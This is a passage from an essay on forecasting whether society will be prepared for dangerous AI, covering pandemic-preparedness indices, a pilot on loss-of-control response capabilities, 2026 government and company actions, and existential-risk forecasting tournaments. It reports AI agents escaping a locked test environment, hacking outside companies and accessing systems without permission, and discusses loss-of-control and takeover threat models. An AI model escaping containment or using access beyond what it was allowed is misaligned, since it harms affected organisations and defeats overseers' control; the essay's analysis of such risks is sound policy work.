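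There are several reasons to be cautious about that result. It disappeared when the team replaced its estimates of excess deaths with those of WHO or *The Economist*. The estimates differ most for countries with low scores, where the team's figures were generally two to three times as high as WHO's. Many of these countries don't record deaths reliably, so all three sets of estimates rely heavily on statistical models. The income-adjusted result for the overall score also had a p-value of 0.0015, which missed the cutoff of 0.0009 that the team had set because it was testing 57 measures at once. Finally, some members of the team worked for NTI, which helps produce the index.

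Both studies used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, so their disagreement comes largely from what they measured and what they adjusted for, rather than from one study having better data.

A newer study suggests that the index may partly measure wealth. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries with complete monthly death records. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths. When advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant in most years. Requiring complete records excluded most poor countries, so the study provides little evidence about them.

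Comparing places within one country avoids some of these problems. In *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, Boyce (2023) tested two preparedness indices across US states during 2020. In the first of three periods, states with higher scores on either index reported more COVID-19 deaths. In the second, states with higher scores on one index had fewer excess deaths. Boyce found no other significant links.

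Even the most favourable global result would be of limited use to a forecaster. If scores and death ratios followed a bell-shaped pattern, a correlation of −0.39 would mean that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen countries had the lower death ratio about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Suppose an audit of AI preparedness were about as informative, with 63% of unprepared societies and 37% of prepared ones failing it. A failed audit would then raise a forecaster's credence that society is unprepared from, say, 60% to 72%.

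### Which parts of the index worked

Some parts of the index predicted deaths better than others. The table shows each part's correlation with the age-adjusted death ratio in the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, before they adjusted for income. A more negative number means a better predictor.

| What the index scored | Correlation with death ratio |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
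| Risk environment as a whole | −0.59 |
| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | −0.41 |
| Overall score | −0.39 |
| Having a national emergency plan | −0.23 |
| Practising the plan in exercises | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

The last two are too weak to distinguish from zero. Exercises may still help, because researchers who see only public documents can learn that an exercise took place but not whether anyone learned from it. Even so, how well a government worked in general predicted deaths better than whether it had prepared specifically for an epidemic. The risk environment was also the only category that still predicted deaths when the team switched to the other two sets of estimates.

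If that pattern holds for AI, forecasters could learn more from a country's general competence than from its AI strategy. But the evidence conflicts here too, since Bollyky and colleagues found no significant link between government effectiveness and either infections or deaths per infection.

The United States shows that a country can have the resources for a crisis without coordinating them well. It had the highest index score in the world, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the 2023 study had lower death ratios. Ledesma and colleagues blame a fragmented response. States adopted different control measures, early rules delayed the use of testing equipment, and officials gave mixed messages. They describe the index as an inventory of resources and plans that was not designed to predict how countries would act in a crisis.

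### Britain's plan for influenza

The United Kingdom ranked second, but its pandemic plan was for influenza, the top risk on the government's register. In the 2017 edition, the government estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, but that a new infectious disease would kill at most about 100. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom.

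The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, examined these preparations in its *Module 1 Full Report* (2024). The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and nobody had properly tested it. When COVID-19 arrived, ministers neither followed nor adapted the strategy, and the government eventually abandoned it (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Chair's statement*, 2024). The inquiry criticised officials for planning only for influenza and found that better preparation might have reduced both deaths and economic damage (The Independent, *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*).

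Putting influenza first was reasonable because it had caused four pandemics since 1918. The mistake was to rely on a plan that would work only if the forecast was right. Coronaviruses were a known danger. SARS had spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, and British officials had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a related disease, in 2016.

Mengesha and colleagues think governments could make the same mistake with AI. Britain's confidential risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. Its public register treats AI as a chronic problem that makes other risks worse, rather than as a possible cause of a sudden emergency. The United States also prepared for too narrow a range of disasters. Of the 15 scenarios it used in the 2000s to decide which emergency capabilities it needed, 12 involved terrorism.

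### Indices that measure something else

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index aims to show how well an economy could adopt AI and benefit from it. According to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026), it covers 174 countries and scores their digital infrastructure, workforce skills and regulation. A country could score highly without having any way to stop a dangerous AI system. High-scoring countries could even be in more danger, because a failure can do more damage where more businesses depend on AI.

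The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades companies rather than countries. Independent experts judge how each company assesses risks, protects its models, shares information and plans for systems that could escape control. In the July 2025 edition, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. These grades could help predict how individual developers will behave, but they don't cover whether anyone outside the companies could respond if the companies' plans failed.

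Rost built a much narrower index, of how ready countries are for the possibility that AI systems can suffer or feel pleasure. AI models helped score 31 countries and other jurisdictions, and experts reviewed the results. The United Kingdom scored highest, with 49 out of 100. The index covers part of the problem of digital minds, but it doesn't help predict whether a country could survive an engineered virus.

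### How much resilience is enough

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring preparedness for dangerous AI. It adapts methods from natural disaster planning to assess three things. Vulnerability means background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on online banking. Coping capacity means the resources a society can use immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and stockpiled medicines. Adaptive capacity means policies that reduce the danger over years, such as training more security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

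A trial of the framework on Australia used public data on cyberattacks and on chemical or biological attacks. Some of the results conflicted. A United Nations agency had placed Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index, but only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Australia scored 100% for real-time disease surveillance on the Global Health Security Index, but only two of six Queensland hospitals surveyed had held training for chemical or biological incidents in the past year. The assessment also includes a B− that the AI model Claude gave Australia's plan for such incidents.

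The trial identified some gaps, such as the lack of any legal requirement to screen DNA orders, but it couldn't show whether Australia was adequately prepared, because Gandhi and colleagues hadn't defined how much resilience would be enough or collected comparable data on other countries. Many of their sources were international rankings, which can't show whether a country is adequately prepared either. Australia's health system ranked fifth in the world on the Global Health Security Index, but a country can rank fifth and still be unprepared.

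The framework also leaves out loss of control over AI systems, the danger that worries many AI researchers most. The team considered including it, but decided that nobody had yet defined the problem well enough to assess a country's capacity to handle it.

### Working backwards from a crisis

The August 2026 pilot by Mengesha and colleagues addresses both problems. It includes loss of control, and it starts from what a response would require, which gives a rough standard for how much preparedness is enough.

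The team chose four dangers: loss of control, concentrated power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each, it picked three yes-or-no features of a crisis. For loss of control, these were whether only a few groups had the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had improved itself. Three such features give eight combinations, and the team looked for scenarios to cover them all. It wanted the scenarios to differ as much as possible, whether or not they were likely.

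It then paired the scenarios with government capabilities, each of which consists of an action and a target, such as cutting off an AI system that people are already using. For every pair, raters answered three questions:

1. Does the crisis call for this capability?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time?
3. Would the response fail without it?

They also rated the capability's effectiveness and its harmful side effects on three-point scales. The full exercise would require rating 65 capabilities in each of 28 scenarios, or 1,820 pairs, but the team had time to rate only 13 of the capabilities.

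In the loss-of-control scenarios, 62% of the pairs involved a capability that the government would need but couldn't improvise. The figure was 57% for concentrated power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies could handle more of the response. The most widely useful capabilities were getting institutions to act and coordinating with other countries. But getting institutions to act would decide the outcome in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing systems already in use. A government could therefore greatly improve its coordination and still be unable to stop the crisis.

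The most important result for forecasting is that some loss-of-control scenarios require 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, all of them would work only 28% of the time. Each would need about a 94% chance for all 12 to have a 50% chance of working together. Shared strengths would improve those odds, as in the earlier example of competent institutions. But the scenarios could also require some of the other 52 capabilities.

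Mengesha and colleagues call their collection of ratings "arguably underpowered" and present the results mainly to show what the method could do with a large panel of experts. Another team might choose different scenarios, and ratings for crises that have never happened are informed guesses. The pilot also measured only what a generally competent government would need, and didn't check what any real government has.

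### Using a capability under pressure

Even a complete audit would not show whether officials would use the capabilities they had. Britain, for example, had a pandemic strategy that ministers didn't use. If there is an 80% chance that a government has a capability, and a 50% chance that a government with the capability would use it in time, the chance of both is 40%. Audits of public documents mostly measure the first probability.

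Tests under realistic conditions give some evidence about the second number. In 2026 the British government assessed all 23 of its emergency response capabilities and, for the first time, had a team look for weaknesses in the assessment. A similar test for AI could measure how quickly officials respond to an unannounced report of an escaped model. But Mengesha and colleagues found that the government hadn't named anyone to work out which capabilities would be needed across departments in an AI crisis.

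Missing capabilities can be stronger evidence of whether a society is prepared than existing ones. Suppose every prepared society has the power to order a shutdown, and so do 60% of unprepared ones. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that society is prepared should raise it to 53% on learning that the power exists. If they learn that it is missing, the chance falls to zero for any danger that can't be handled without it.

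That last condition is hard to meet. Burundi lacked much of what the Global Health Security Index counted and still had low estimated rates of infection and death. Governments can also fill some gaps late. In March 2020, the British Parliament took six days to pass the Coronavirus Act, which gave ministers sweeping new powers. That might be fast enough to deal with an AI system that spreads slowly, but not with one that copies itself to new servers within hours.

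## What governments and companies have done so far

The 2013 argument for hope was that visible signals would come, leaders would take measures in response, and those measures would be enough. Since April 2026, AI companies have given governments a lot to react to. By early December 2026, the signals had come and leaders had taken some measures, but those measures were not yet enough.

### The signals came

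On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. The flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic let only selected organisations use the model, so that they could secure their software first. In June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* by the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

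On 4 June Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies. By late September Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had also reported an incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

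Company heads also gave public warnings. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published a 20,000-word essay on the dangers in January, which Kahn (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. On 30 November the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on AI within hours of one another. That day Anthropic also disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, but it alarmed cryptographers enough to form an emergency review group, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

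In 2013 Muehlhauser thought there was a more than 10% chance that no visible signals would precede powerful AI. Such signals have since appeared, at least for hacking and for AI systems that escape their tests. Christiano's expectation that serious observers would see powerful AI coming has also held up well.

People can see a signal and still disagree about what it means. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of an Anthropic researcher that set off September's debate (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary", one of several such reactions in Curi (2026), *Washington's message to AI execs*. Politicians have some reason to discount warnings from people who sell the product, since a model that sounds frightening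 also sounds powerful. The escapes are better evidence than the essays because they embarrassed the companies that reported them.

The signals also give little evidence about whether society would get a warning before someone used AI to seize power or build a biological weapon. None involved damage close to the scale that Carlsmith thought might lead to research bans, so his disagreement with Soares about how leaders would react to a real disaster remains unresolved.

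### Washington changes course

Warning signs led the US government to act. Trump abolished President Biden's system of safety reviews when he took office in January 2025. On 4 May 2026, four weeks after the Mythos announcement, the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering testing powerful models before release. In response, the Future of Life Institute described Mythos as a wake-up call (Hardin 2026, *White House working group on AI*). Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* noted that the reversal had taken 17 months.

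President Trump's executive order on AI model review required officials to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme was voluntary, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that the order must not be read as authorising mandatory licences. Officials had until 1 August to design the scheme, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

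The government intervened sooner than that. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, with added safeguards. Three days later the government used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models and could not restore them until 1 July. Later in June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to users the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure and said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

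### Whether this is licensing

Many observers concluded that the United States now licenses AI models in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) presents the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof that the "voluntary" scheme was never voluntary. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) sees the GPT-5.6 decision as the important one because it showed that the government wasn't just singling out Anthropic.

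The legal case against this reading is strong. Just Security pointed out that the president needed either an existing law or a new one from Congress to create a licensing system, and the order didn't rely on an existing law. Courts would have stopped any attempt without that authority. But this is much less of an obstacle to informal pressure than to a formal permit scheme, because a company that agrees to wait has nothing to sue over. The June directive also came after the models were public, so the Forecasting Research Institute didn't count it as a restriction on a release in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

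The government has shown that it can remove a commercial model from the market within days, which an auditor might have doubted in 2025. For a forecaster, that capability matters more than the label. It is less clear whether the government can do this reliably. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still couldn't tell which models the framework covered or who had access to it, as described in *The Many Open Questions*. Companies can't prepare to meet a standard they haven't seen, and a later president could stop applying the pressure.

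Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result of the June directive an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suspected that the administration was mainly punishing Anthropic, which it had been feuding with over military uses of Claude. If so, the directive is weaker evidence that officials would act against a dangerous model from a company they liked. It would also show how preparing for one danger can worsen another, since a government that wants to concentrate power could use an unpublished authority to decide who may sell AI.

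### Congress, Europe and China

Congress produced many proposals but passed no law. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California already requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, so a weak federal law that replaced such rules could leave the country less prepared.

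The escape of OpenAI's agents changed what some members of Congress asked for. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam tried to add rules on containing AI models to a House bill called the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September Senate negotiators went further. They wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models, though they too would have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their own bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes their agreement as unusual.

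Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited Trump's continued opposition to regulation. By the end of September, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection had also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

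The November elections may change this. Democrats won both houses and will take control in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. But hearings don't bind companies, and overriding a Trump veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

The European Union has a law, the AI Act, but has postponed part of it. The act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, at least a year later than planned. The delay suggests that institutions are slow to act, but it matters less for catastrophic risk, since those duties mostly concern harms such as discrimination and unsafe products. Article 93 is more relevant to that risk because it allows the European Commission to have a general-purpose model restricted or withdrawn. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected those powers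 to take effect in August 2026. The Commission had also reached a deal in June for access to Mythos.

China has mainly announced plans. On 3 November its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. China and the United States have begun to cooperate modestly. Trump reported discussing AI "guardrails" with Xi Jinping in May, according to *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an article from a think tank that supports him. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, so an AI hotline this early would be encouraging. It would help with accidents, but neither country has agreed to limit what it builds.

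### What the companies did

On 29 September, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new name for all AI. Companies that train the most capable models are to have four layers of control: safeguards during training and use, an internal team that checks the safeguards, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. They should also make sure that their models don't hack other systems, a clear response to the summer's incidents. The accord created no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

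Some companies have agreed to give outside evaluators internal access. In October Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI agreed to host four outside groups, including METR. The groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. This is an improvement on companies evaluating themselves, since outsiders with this access can examine models before release. The obvious weakness is that each company chose its evaluators, wrote the terms, and could presumably end the arrangement.

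In a July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees made a more ambitious request: that the US government help build the tools it would need to slow AI development if that became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 a day later. The letter did not ask for a slowdown itself, and OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for one "at some point in the future".

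By the autumn Amodei thought that point had come. On 12 September he called for a slower pace, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he set out five elements of a possible law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most capable models. VandeHei and Allen report that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training as well as releases. OpenAI's leaders proposed a shared limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which companies could raise only after proving that their safeguards worked.

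Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can easily afford, but the many businesses that build small custom models can't. This is a good objection to applying the same rules to everyone. Exempting small models would address it, but safety advocates worry about those too, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. A rule can also be necessary even if it benefits the companies that ask for it. For example, DuPont was well placed to profit from the limits on CFCs in the ozone treaty, which worked.

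Two of the people Muehlhauser quoted in 2013 look partly right about the companies. Anna Salamon expected the shared danger to encourage cooperation, and in 2026 rival companies did ask for common rules. James Miller feared a race despite the danger. Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which is close to Miller's reasoning. The largest known voluntary concession by any company is fairly small. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks and pushed back some releases.

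On the day of the accord, Basu recounts, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety concerns raised by people inside the company, months before its models started breaking into other systems. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without disclosing incidents in which Claude models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials on 8 October, and it says it did so once its reviews were complete. That may well be true, but the company still decided when the government would learn that government websites had been affected.

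### Announced, enacted and enforced

Counting announcements gives a forecaster a much more hopeful picture than counting enforced rules. The table shows how far each measure had progressed by early December 2026.

| Measure | How far it had got | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| US early access to models | Ordered in June, with unpublished terms | Nobody formally, but the government applied pressure |
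| Export controls on two Anthropic models | Enforced on 12 June, lifted by 1 July | US government |
| White House accord | Signed in September | Nobody |
| Federal AI safety law | Several drafts, none enacted | Nobody yet |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Enacted, but postponed to 2027 and 2028 | EU and national authorities, later |
| China's new AI legislation | Announced | Nobody yet |
| Embedded evaluators | Started at Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies themselves |
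| Delay between using one model and building the next | Proposed by Amodei | Nobody yet |

The only US government action described here that forced a company to withdraw a model used a law written for other purposes. VandeHei and Allen summed up the eleven weeks after Amodei's first call as "no new laws, no real enforcement". This summary is fair for that period, though it leaves out the June directive and the rules California and the EU already had.

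### How fast institutions moved

Measured by the calendar, the executive branch was quick and the legislature wasn't.

| Signal | Response | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos announced, 7 April | Executive order, 2 June | 8 weeks |
| Fable 5 released, 9 June | Export-control directive, 12 June | 3 days |
| OpenAI discloses escaped agents, 21 July | White House accord, 29 September | 10 weeks |
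| OpenAI discloses escaped agents, 21 July | Federal law on containing AI | None after 19 weeks |
| Amodei calls for a slower pace, 12 September | Federal law on pacing AI | None after 11 weeks |

Eight weeks is short compared with the eight years between the first talks on nuclear tests and a partial ban, but AI is developing faster than nuclear weapons did. Anthropic began selling a model of the same class as Mythos nine weeks after announcing Mythos, when the government had an order but not yet a framework for carrying it out. The government therefore had to act after the release, although the order was meant to let it examine models before release.

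Laws take even longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and some of its main duties will not apply until December 2027, more than six and a half years later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-talking tree. He noted that AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

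In 2013, Wei Dai worried that any attempt to slow down AI development would probably come too late, and his worry fits this pattern well. People have since called for a slowdown, but nobody knows whether there is still time for one.

### Whether the measures are enough

Nearly all the measures apply when a company releases a model, but several of the dangers arise earlier. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing. According to reporting cited by VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI and Anthropic are already running models internally that many of their employees consider unsafe to release. A company can use such a model to build its successor without releasing anything. Early access for the government wouldn't necessarily help with this internal use. Amodei's proposed waiting period would, but it has no legal force.

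Governments also depend on companies to tell them when something goes wrong. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argued after the escapes that voluntary reports were not enough. Arnold wanted mandatory reporting, powers to investigate, more visibility into how companies use models internally, and a government response prepared before the next major incident. By December the administration was still working on a reporting process, which companies found hard to follow. Mengesha and colleagues had asked who would notice an escaped model and who could shut it down. Usually, the company was still the one that would notice, and only if it looked.

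Some of the record is more reassuring. Companies disclosed the escapes, the known damage was limited, and the government showed that it could act within days. Christiano had predicted that society would practise on gradually harder control problems, and the summer of 2026 looks like an example. Such practice helps only if people learn from it. The accord's wording on hacking suggests that they learned something, but Anthropic kept reporting new incidents for months.

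The measures in force are not adequate preparation for AI much more capable than today's, and the leaders of the main companies agree. How this should change a forecast is less clear. The illustrative numbers for the 2013 argument were a 90% chance of signals, a 60% chance that measures would follow, and a 50% chance that those measures would be sufficient, for a total of about 27% by the main route. Signals are now certain. Someone impressed by how quickly leaders acted might raise the chance of measures to 80%, which brings the total to 40%. If they also lowered the chance of sufficiency to 30% because the measures are voluntary, the total would be 24%. The year's events settled the first step and provided a fair amount of evidence about the second, but most of the remaining uncertainty is about the third.

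### What the record can't show

No government has yet had to find and shut down an AI system that was resisting it, or to stop a rival country from building one. The June directive worked because Anthropic obeyed it. Success in easy cases is weak evidence that governments would succeed in harder ones, as Britain's preparations for influenza showed.

The lack of a federal law in 2026 is also weak evidence that society will be unprepared, because even a society that will eventually be ready might not have acted yet. Suppose that 90% of societies that end up unprepared would have no federal law at this stage, compared with 70% of those that end up prepared. Someone who was 60% confident that society would be unprepared should then become only 66% confident. The lack of a law would be much stronger evidence in two years' time, or after a large disaster.

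A late surge of effort is quite possible. Congress approved the 2008 bank rescue in under three weeks, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days. The new Congress has more reason to act than the old one, and the public would support action, since Curi cites a poll in which most Americans thought AI was bad for society. Outsiders may also underestimate what governments have already done, because the US framework and its tests are secret.

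A surge of effort can only supply what people can build quickly. Legislators can take as little as a week to write a power to halt AI training, but it takes much longer to develop inspectors who understand the models and ways for rival countries to check that others have stopped. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues suggests that many of the capabilities needed to respond to a loss of control can't be improvised. The employees who signed the July letter wanted work on such tools to start before anyone knew whether the tools would be needed. Four months later, the US government had published no plan for building them.

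## What experts and forecasters predict

Researchers have asked hundreds of experts when powerful AI will arrive and whether it will kill large numbers of people. They have rarely asked whether institutions will be ready for it, so these surveys give mostly indirect evidence about preparedness.

Anyone who forecasts the chance of a catastrophe must also guess how prepared society will be. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Bridget Williams acknowledged this as a limitation of the institute's tournament on existential risk. The organisers wanted overall estimates, so participants had to make their own assumptions about which policies governments would adopt.

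Two people can agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe but disagree widely on the probability that society will be unprepared. Suppose both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% overall and at 2% if society is prepared. If one of them thinks the chance is 50% in an unprepared society, she must think society has about a 17% chance of being unprepared. If the other thinks the chance is only 12% in an unprepared society, he must think society has an 80% chance of being unprepared.

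### The persuasion tournament

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, in another post written with the institute, reverses these numbers, which must be a mistake because her own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

Participants went through four stages. They first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons, and later worked in teams, where they tried to persuade one another and could revise their numbers. Each team wrote up the best argument for its median forecast and arguments for higher and lower ones. The institute gave prizes for good explanations. For dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

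| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. An AI takeover that left most people alive would count as neither, though Carlsmith would call it an existential catastrophe. The medians also don't show how much forecasters disagreed. For example, superforecasters' first answers on extinction by 2030 ranged from zero to 21.9%.

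These forecasts include futures in which AI never becomes very powerful, where preparedness matters much less. In a follow-up survey, participants had to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or had changed the world about as much. The median superforecaster then gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with 0.225% without that assumption. The median AI expert gave 6%, compared with 2%.

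Hadshar presents this as a more than fourfold rise for the superforecasters, but much of the rise may come from a change in the question's wording. The tournament question covered extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up covered extinction from any cause. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament medians for extinction from any cause were already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The groups who answered weren't identical, so the match with the follow-up figures may be partly luck, but it would still be unwise to read much into the rise.

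Some of the teams' arguments were about preparedness. Optimists expected people to keep AI out of critical systems because the danger would be obvious, and expected regulation to reduce the risk. Pessimists thought AI would be so much more efficient that people would hand over control anyway. They also worried that nobody would spend enough on safety, partly because each country or company could leave it to the others and partly because the risk sounds strange.

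Participants who thought the risk from AI was low still wanted more work on it. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first in only one case, when the survey after the tournament asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks. They seem to have thought AI was neglected, which matters as much to a donor as the size of the risk.

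### Why few people changed their minds

Neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed because they faced little risk of soon being proved wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

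The second finding is better evidence of bias than the first, because someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100.

Participants gave more mundane explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, noticed nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion over far too many questions, and he couldn't get sceptics to look closely at recent progress, which many of them took for hype. Scott Alexander quotes this account at length in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details in the meantime. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

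The tournament also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most didn't want to change their forecasts, which suggests that the timing doesn't explain the superforecasters' low numbers.

Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He thought he should give weight to the views of so many capable people, so he lowered his estimate to 20–25%, still far above either group's. He gave their numbers less weight after reading McCluskey's description of their arguments. This is reasonable if the arguments described were typical, but the description comes from one person who saw a small part of the tournament.

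### How the forecasts had done by 2025

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with those answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

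| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Language models improving faster than expected would explain all four results, so they aren't independent evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. If they were independent, they would favour that view by about 65 to 1. The evidence is much weaker than that, perhaps closer to a single result, which would favour the experts by between two and four to one.

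A different group of experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

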